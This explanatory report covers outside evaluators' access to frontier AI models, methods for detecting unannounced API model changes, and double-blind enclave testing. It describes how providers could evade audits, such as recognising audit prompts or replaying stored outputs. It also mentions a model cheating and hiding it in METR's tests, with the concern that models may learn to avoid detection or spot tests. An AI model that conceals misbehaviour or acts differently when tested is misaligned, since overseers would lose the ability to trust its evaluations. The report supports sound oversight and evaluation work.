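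### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Evaluators' access terms are hard to compare because there is no common way to describe them. Charnock and colleagues propose one for tests of dangerous capabilities. They separate the depth of evaluators' access to the model, the information the developer gives them about it, and the time they have to test it.

Their black-box category is wider than an ordinary customer's access. It can include the raw chain of thought, a helpful-only version, checkpoints from different stages of training and the ability to turn filters on or off, because none of these exposes the model's weights or activations. Two evaluators with "black-box access" may therefore have quite different chances of finding a problem.

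Information covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's test results and its safeguards. For test results, a developer might at a minimum answer yes or no when evaluators ask whether its own findings conflict with theirs. METR has received such an assurance from OpenAI. A more forthcoming developer would describe its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the most forthcoming would share complete reports and transcripts.

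Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the extras above | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | More on test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
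| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods and full access to the filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A jump large enough that the release decision depends on the tests |

METR's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AL1 on this scale. Apollo Research and the UK institute's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too brief to qualify as AL1. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies, since developers have already offered many of its parts at various times. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

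Charnock and colleagues also wrote that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer contradicts this, and Google's may too. The researchers acknowledge that they had to rely on public information, which may not match what companies provide.

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden one-word answer once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the word is a single token, an evaluator who can read token probabilities may find the word's 0.1% probability in a single run, which helps when time is short. But extensive documentation is little use to an evaluator with a week to read it, and even a complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator without white-box tools find a backdoor.

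### What European rules require

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if a reasonable search turns up no qualified evaluator.

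According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as computing budgets. Examples of access include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

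It leaves open which access is appropriate for which test. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they concede that other readings are possible. One problem with their reading is that the standard could fall if every company offered less access. This is because best practice depends partly on what model providers accept as the best way to assess risk, and Charnock and colleagues support AL1 partly by pointing to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon already do.

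Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

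However, outside evaluators can get access under Article 92 only if the Commission opens an evaluation and appoints them. The article also sets no minimum depth or length of access, so the Commission has to decide both case by case.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about losing the model or the knowledge that went into it, and even grey-box access can reveal some information about the model. A language model typically calculates its scores for the next token by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix. With V possible tokens, each prompt produces a list of V scores. These lists all lie in a space of at most h dimensions, however many prompts someone sends. An attacker can therefore work out h, the model's internal width, by collecting more than h lists and counting how many are linearly independent. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of attack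 in 2024 to steal part of a production language model. The stolen part is far too little to run a copy, but the attack helps explain why companies hesitate to reveal token probabilities.

Deeper access brings other risks. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or studies its filters learns how to get around its safeguards, and her notes would be valuable to an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

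Developers' staff also have to spend time setting up secure access, answering questions and supervising the work, often just before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, adds that outsiders may not be able to repeat a company's tests exactly. They need a nearly identical model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, and sometimes infrastructure that the company cannot share securely.

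OpenAI avoided that problem with its open model gpt-oss. To estimate how dangerous the model could become in malicious hands, the company fine-tuned it, then asked outsiders to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work. Their comments led to changes in the final process. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but reviewers who don't run the tests can miss mistakes in how the company carried them out.

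Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks by borrowing methods from other industries, with temporary accounts, supervised document rooms, non-disclosure agreements and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. That seems right for documents and API access, but it is less obvious for weights because a thief needs to copy them only once.

### The RUSI matrix and its safeguards

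Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) break down the security problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their Access–Risk Matrix pairs each kind of access with the ways it could go wrong. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support, and drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

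A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access helps but is not the main route, and a low one means that it contributes only a little or indirectly. This is part of the matrix:

| What evaluators can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
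| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read internals, including weights | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. They describe their risk ratings as indicative, and many rest on expert judgement because companies disclose few incidents. Most of their real-world examples do not involve evaluators, though one comes close. In February 2023, Meta shared LLaMA with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

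The matrix would be more useful for decisions about evaluators if it measured the risk they add. It rates sending prompts high for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can also send prompts once a model is on sale. The second row groups evaluators who can view a few activations with those who can read all the weights, and rates both high for theft. A developer could cite that rating to refuse both, although only an evaluator who can read all the weights could steal the model.

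Hurel and colleagues recommend guarding against theft with session logs and secure enclaves, environments that block file exports. They suggest that evaluators fine-tune only an isolated copy, to protect against tampering with safeguards. They also recommend ordinary computer security measures, such as hardware keys and passwords that expire automatically. Finally, they want contracts that require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

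Some of these security measures conflict with what evaluators need. Session logs and reviews of query patterns can detect theft, but they also show the developer what the tests contain, which is why the EU code requires permission before a company stores or analyses these records. A developer that knows the tests could train the next model to pass them. Hurel and colleagues also list long-term, systematic querying as a security risk because it lets someone extract information gradually, but an evaluator who wants to follow a model for a year would have to query it that way.

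They hope that developers and evaluators will agree on shared terms, and suggest AL1 to AL3. But they place the raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL2, whereas the original scheme by Charnock and colleagues places them in AL1. Two contracts that both specify "AL1" could therefore give evaluators quite different access.

### Why pre-release access runs out

Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may change a model so much during the 20 business days before release that the version evaluators tested is a poor guide to the one customers get. A longer testing window gives evaluators more time but makes them start on an older version. OpenAI partly dealt with this for GPT-5 by giving outside evaluators both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Evaluators then have to decide which earlier tests to repeat in the last few days.

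Models can continue to change after launch. About a month after the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, the UK institute tested a newer checkpoint of the model on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer checkpoint's capabilities.

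New products can also put the same model to new uses. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and, on 29 September, added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone who tested only the model before its release would not have tested these agents. The UK institute suggests new tests after significant changes like this, including added tools or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also suggests them when outsiders find new ways to draw out a model's abilities, which can happen even if the developer changes nothing.

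Once special access ends, evaluators may have only the public API. In that case, they cannot repeat tests that relied on the raw chain of thought or a version of the model without safeguards, and rate limits may keep them from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. They can still check the public API's outputs for signs that the model has changed.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model behaved much better, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that traditional pre-release testing cannot settle whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so more days before launch would not solve the problem. One METR researcher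 got a closer view by working inside Anthropic for weeks, as METR (2026) describes in its June progress report.

The EU code provides for some access after release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give selected independent evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' chains of thought, to help monitor models already on the market. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Each company chooses its own evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

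### A safe harbour for researchers

Everyone else tests under the public terms of service. These commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards or obtain dangerous material, but a safety test may require both. Automated monitoring can mistake a researcher's jailbreak attempts for an attacker's, so the company may suspend her account halfway through a study. Some researchers also fear legal action if they publish.

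*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. It also calls for protection against account suspensions, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still can't finish a study without an account. Independent reviewers would assess researchers' applications so that companies couldn't pick only friendly evaluators.

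One objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Independent review before testing begins is a reasonable answer for planned studies, but it is slower and less useful for someone who finds a flaw by accident. Hurel and colleagues recommend including liability waivers and safe-harbour clauses in contracts, which would help evaluators who already have one. They also describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of security researchers and gives them a more permissive model but does not cover other kinds of safety testing.

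A safe harbour is easy for a developer to offer because it requires no new technical access. For the same reason, it would not give researchers a model's hidden reasoning, a version without filters or a snapshot the company has withdrawn.

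## Monitoring commercial APIs for unannounced model changes

An evaluator's earlier results are of limited use unless the public API still serves the model she tested, and even the company may not know whether it does. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Three times that same year, X users got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites both cases to show why outsiders need their own checks.

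### Model Equality Testing

Asking the same question twice is not enough. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so a different answer proves nothing, and an auditor has to compare whole distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) set out a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor picks some prompts and collects answers from today's API and from a reference, which can be the same API at an earlier date or a copy of the model that she trusts. If P is the reference's distribution of answers y to a prompt x, and Q is the API's, the null hypothesis is

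P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test.

She rejects this hypothesis only if the two samples differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar the answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the two:

MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

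Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two answers from the API to the same prompt, and k measures similarity. Of the measures tested, the most effective counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both samples come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the samples as within them, so the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a weather forecast in three words. Last month the API answered "mild and sunny" four times, and today it answers "mild but cloudy" four times. Any two old answers match in all three positions, as do any two new ones, but an old answer and a new one match only in the first. The MMD is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4.

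To judge whether an MMD of 4 is large, the auditor divides the eight answers into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only two of these splits, the real one and its mirror image, give a value as high as 4. The p-value is 2/70, or about 3%, so at the usual 5% threshold she concludes that the API has changed. If just one of today's answers had been "mild and sunny", the MMD would have been 2. Ten of the 70 splits would then give at least that value, for a p-value of 14%, and she could not have ruled out chance.

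Gao and colleagues found that the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4% with 25 prompts, ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer. The changes were watermarks and several degrees of quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

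Many APIs return plain text instead of separate tokens, so the auditor has to compare answers character by character, which makes the test less sensitive. With this comparison, it detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), spending no more than a dollar on each audit. All the endpoints offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could compare their outputs with those of the original weights. Eleven endpoints served something measurably different from Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed on all of them. Coauthor Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses, and it states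 that the company did not see the results before publication.

A failed test does not identify the cause, which might be quantization, a hidden setting or a different model. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Has the model changed, or is it the wrong model?

An auditor can use the same statistics to test whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date or whether it matches a particular model. The first test needs only responses she saved on that date. The second requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

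This limits what anyone can prove about a company's own API. An evaluator can compare today's GPT-6 Astra with last month's. If OpenAI had been serving a cheaper version since before she collected her first sample, however, the two months would match and she would find nothing wrong. For a reseller of Astra the position is better, because she can use OpenAI's API as the reference. She then learns whether the reseller serves what OpenAI serves, but still has to take OpenAI's word for what that is. (Hardware attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the code it is running, is another way to prove a model's identity, but the provider has to set it up.)

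An evaluator should save a baseline of the model's answers while she runs her main tests, because she can't collect past answers later. The prices below are low enough that she has little reason not to.

### Watching for changes with a single token

Few people continuously checked commercial APIs for unannounced model changes before 2025 because of the cost. One attempt, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper method.

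An auditor sends the API a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because the servers process each request alongside other customers' requests and may use different chips. The auditor therefore repeats the request, averages each candidate's log probability, and compares the averages from two dates. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, the auditor then shuffles the samples between the two dates and compares the averages again.

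Tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking achieved an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example, or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. Model Equality Testing matched that reliability only when half the weights were removed. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

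Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they recorded a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, which is modest evidence that its snapshots stay fixed. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

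The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. In a March 2025 survey, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among the companies that do not provide them. Providers can also obstruct monitoring unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there.

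### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin and colleagues got round the need for log probabilities in 2026 with a method called B3IT. It depends on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, which they call border inputs. A model gives each token a score, and the odds of the top token against the runner-up are

exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose T is 0.01. If the scores are tied, each token appears about half the time. If a small update moves them apart by 0.05, the odds become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and one of the tokens practically disappears. On an ordinary prompt, where the scores might start 2 apart, the same update makes no visible difference because the top token was already certain to win.

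Exact ties for the most likely token should be very rare, but rounding and noise on the servers make them common enough to find. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the ones that get more than one answer. She then samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. Each later check takes only three samples from each of five prompts.

Three samples from one prompt would be far too few. If two tokens are still tied, there is a one in four chance that all three samples show the same token, which looks just like a change. Averaging over five prompts reduces this risk, and the study of commercial endpoints also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

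In tests on altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

On commercial services, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for up to 78% of 131 endpoints. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, so a customer who did not read the changelog could have kept testing the replacement under the old name.

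These were cheap endpoints, and the method may not work as well on the strongest closed models. It failed on two OpenAI open-weight models served by Amazon because Amazon's API hid their reasoning, including the first token. APIs for the leading closed models also hide reasoning, so an auditor would need a setting that turns reasoning off.

Neither method reveals much about filters. A prompt like "x" should never trigger a safety classifier, so a company could make its classifiers much stricter or looser without changing the result. To monitor safeguards, an evaluator needs to resend prompts that the filters sometimes block.

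### Checking that an endpoint serves the right model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for auditors who have a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores the API's answer to a prompt along with a batch of answers from her copy, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If both are the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it keeps landing near one end, the models differ.

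The method uses ordinary-looking prompts, so a dishonest provider has trouble spotting the audit. It detects quantization and harmful fine-tuning as well as complete substitution. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it against a provider who knows the method. It also requires a local copy of the model, so it works only for open models.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the official API as the reference instead. Their method, *KBF*, uses obscure facts that a model can only just recall or consistently gets wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. The answer need not be correct, as long as the model gives it consistently and other models often don't.

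The auditor first gets the official model to suggest such questions and keeps those it answers consistently. She then asks them all again to see how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on three of 224 questions (1.3%). Because that rate could be low by chance, the method uses its 99% upper confidence bound, about 4.4%. Finally, she puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and applies a binomial test. An endpoint that gives 224 usable answers fails if 16 or more of them differ from the stored answers, since a true disagreement rate of 4.4% would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

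Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions they considered, in which one model replaced another from the same or a higher price tier. It raised no false alarms when they retested the 16 real models, or when they tested 28 endpoints with new questions in September 2026. The 28 endpoints included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the method works on recent closed models. An audit of Astra costs about $0.67 after the initial setup.

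KBF is deliberately insensitive to small changes, and it flagged none of nine quantized versions. It also accepted honest endpoints when the researchers varied the system prompt and temperature, while Model Equality Testing rejected 29 out of 30 in the same trials. Model Equality Testing's sensitivity is a serious fault for an auditor about to accuse a reseller of fraud, but it is closer to what an evaluator needs to detect any change in the system.

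The questions can also reveal larger changes over time. When the researchers retested 11 endpoints after 179 days, ten still matched their original answers. For the other, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.AI, the rate of disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

| Method | Reference | What the API must return | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | Text | $146 a year for hourly checks | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, more than half the time |
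| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy | Text | Queries, plus hardware to run the copy | Quantization |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier answers | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | Earlier answers | The first token or word | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning |
| KBF | The official API | Short factual answers | Up to $0.67 per audit | A different model, including one from the same family |

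The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. An evaluator could sensibly combine a cheap hourly test for changes with a slower check of what changed, and then repeat her own safety tests. Repeating the safety tests matters because the size of a statistical difference is a poor guide to its importance. In Gao and colleagues' data, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed.

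### Resold access

Resellers that substitute one model for another have probably already affected published research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official API is unavailable, and traced their use to 187 academic papers.

The researchers tested eight models through each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting tool that guesses a model's identity from its answers matched the endpoint to a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

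Safety results also differed. In one jailbreak test, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. Testing only the resold versions would have made Google's model look safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprints are not proof. In a controlled trial with known substitutions, the fingerprinting tool missed 5% of them and Model Equality Testing missed nearly 19%. But Fang and colleagues found a similar problem using a different method, KBF, which flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven resale platforms. Ten of those were labeled as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. Evaluators should buy access from the developer or a documented distributor where they can, and name the supplier in their papers.

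### How a provider can beat the tests

Cai and colleagues examined whether detection methods work when a provider tries to evade them. Quantization alone defeats several simple methods. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, at full precision and 77.8% after quantization. Asking a model to identify itself does not help either, since its answer may give the model family but not the precision, and a system prompt can instruct it to answer falsely.

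A provider can also substitute the cheaper model only some of the time. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers. This is because the MMD is proportional to the square of the substitute's share of the answers, so at 20% it is only 4% of what it would be under full substitution.

KBF detects substitutes more easily when they differ clearly from the original model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it had a 95% chance of detecting a budget substitute once the substitute handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of similar quality, that share was between 22% and 55%. The simulations assume that the provider randomly chooses which requests to send to the substitute, regardless of sender or content.

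A smarter provider could violate that assumption by recognising well-known benchmark questions, sending them to the genuine model and serving everyone else the cheap one. The least expensive monitoring methods are particularly vulnerable to this because they send requests that few ordinary customers would, such as the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could identify such requests or store the old log probabilities and replay them. They argue that getting caught would harm the provider more than an undisclosed update would, which seems right for a large company but less so for an anonymous reseller.

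Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to outsiders works reliably against a determined provider. The newer tests make cheating harder, but none of them solves this problem.

### Keeping the audited answers and changing the rest

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analyse that problem mathematically in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They imagine a company that passes an audit and then replaces its model with one that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked but may answer any other question differently.

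Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two groups. An auditor checks 50 from each group, finds that the model approves 25 from each, and sees no bias. The bank then switches to a model that makes the same decisions about those 100 people but approves everyone else in the first group and rejects everyone else in the second. It now approves 95% of one group and 5% of the other. If the auditor checks the same 100 people again, she gets the same answers.

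In this example, the gap between the groups' approval rates could be anywhere from −90 to +90 percentage points after a perfectly clean audit. Godinot and colleagues prove a general formula for models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. The width of the range still open to the company is

2 − (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each group that the auditor checked. Here that is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 percentage points. The formula includes how many people she checked in each group but not which ones. However cleverly she picks her questions, she cannot do better than a random sample with the same number from each group.

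A company has less room to manipulate a simpler model in this way, because each of the model's answers limits what the others can be. In experiments on larger datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that linear models were hard to manipulate, while more flexible tree-based models could be close to the theoretical worst case.

The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions over a fixed set of cases, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot. Retraining a language model to keep thousands of chosen answers and change the rest would also be awkward. But a provider that can recognise the auditor's prompts could send them to the old model instead.

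### What repeated and hidden queries can fix

Repeating the same questions shows whether the model's answers to those questions have changed. This catches accidental changes and ordinary updates, which tend to affect a model's behaviour everywhere. These may be most of what an evaluator has to worry about in practice, but the method does not work against the bank in the example.

An evaluator who asked new random questions would catch the bank almost immediately, because it changed so many of its other decisions. But she has to ask them after the switch, and the bank can switch again once the second audit is over. Each audit is evidence about the period when it took place, so she has to keep asking new questions if she wants continuing assurance. Even then, her samples can miss very rare changes.

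Hidden queries address the cause more directly, because a provider that cannot tell audits from normal traffic does not know which answers to preserve. It has to behave well towards everyone or risk being caught. With both the rank-based test and KBF, auditors try to hide their queries by using prompts that resemble ordinary use. KBF also lets auditors generate new questions privately for each audit.

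Even if the prompts look ordinary, the account, payment details and timing of requests may reveal a test to the provider. Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to hide. A factual question about a chemical can pass for a student's homework, but a long series of requests for help with malware looks like either an attack or an evaluation. The model may also detect a test that the provider has not noticed.

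### How a digital twin would prove that it still matches

A digital twin of a closed model would need this kind of test for as long as it is in use, because the deployed system keeps changing. An evaluator would have to send the same prompts to the twin and the public API at regular intervals and check whether the answers still came from the same distribution. Otherwise, she could not tell whether a problem she found in the twin still existed in the product.

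The twin would serve as the reference copy that outsiders now lack. They could then use the rank-based test on a closed model, provided they could score text with the twin. But the developer would control both the twin and the API, so a match would show only that the two agree, not that either is the model described in the company's documentation. If they stopped matching, the evaluator would know that at least one had changed, but she might need the developer's records to find out which.

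She would also have to decide how strict to make the test. When Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines and through commercial APIs, with randomness turned off, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. Differences in chips and software are enough to cause this, so a very sensitive test could reject a good twin. A lenient test like KBF could pass a twin that gives the same answers about obscure facts but lacks the latest safety training. For a twin used to study refusals, the comparison should include prompts that the deployed system sometimes refuses and run often enough to catch an update before the evaluator publishes results from the old version.

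## Gemini Flash Lite: testing a copy inside a secure enclave

Google has already let outsiders test a copy of one of its closed models, though only briefly. In a pilot announced on 27 August 2026, two evaluators put confidential questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, which hides its contents even from the machine's operator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the method double-blind because the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

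Five organisations took part. Google DeepMind supplied the model, which ran on Google's cloud. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, contributed PySyft, an open-source program that lets each side submit code and data and approve what the other wants to run. One evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which brought its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The other was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026 to work out how to audit AI companies.

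AVERI got its prompts from MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language. According to the joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot drew on a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The topics included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

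AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves. Google then received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises Carly Tryens's pilot report for AVERI. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

The participants call Flash Lite "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its standing. It had been generally available for more than a year, and Google had introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. It also fits on a single graphics chip. It was still a sensible choice for a first attempt, because a leak would have harmed Google much less than a leak of its newest model.

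Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure that comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its H100 chip, not from the pilot. They don't report the financial cost, and say that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

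### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, just as developers guard their weights. When an evaluator tests a model through an API, the developer receives the questions in plain text. If they end up in training data, even by accident, they are no longer a fair test of the next model. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator cannot easily check that it hasn't.

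Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put this in terms of sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something that the other wants to hide. It is mutual when this happens in both directions:

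P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In words, the first two sets have something in common, and so do the second two.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret prompts for a model whose weights are also secret. The test has to run on a computer that holds both, so normally either the evaluator gets the weights or the developer gets the prompts. An enclave can avoid both disclosures by running the test on a machine that neither side can look into. The evaluator then needs only the answers and an assurance that the right model produced them. That assurance, which Bucknall and colleagues also count as information, is harder to get than it sounds.

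An enclave does not resolve every conflict on their list. Evaluators may also need training data, activations or a version of the model without safeguards, all of which developers may want to keep private. Even the identity of the exact version being tested can be sensitive. A company has an incentive to be vague about it, because it could then give evaluators a cautious version and sell customers a more useful one.

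Secret prompts are especially valuable to an evaluator who wants to follow a model over time. If she reveals 1,000 prompts to the developer with every release, a stock of 12,000 lasts 12 releases, but she can reuse prompts the developer never sees. Secrecy also prevents the manipulation that Godinot and colleagues analysed, because a company cannot preserve its answers to questions it has never seen.

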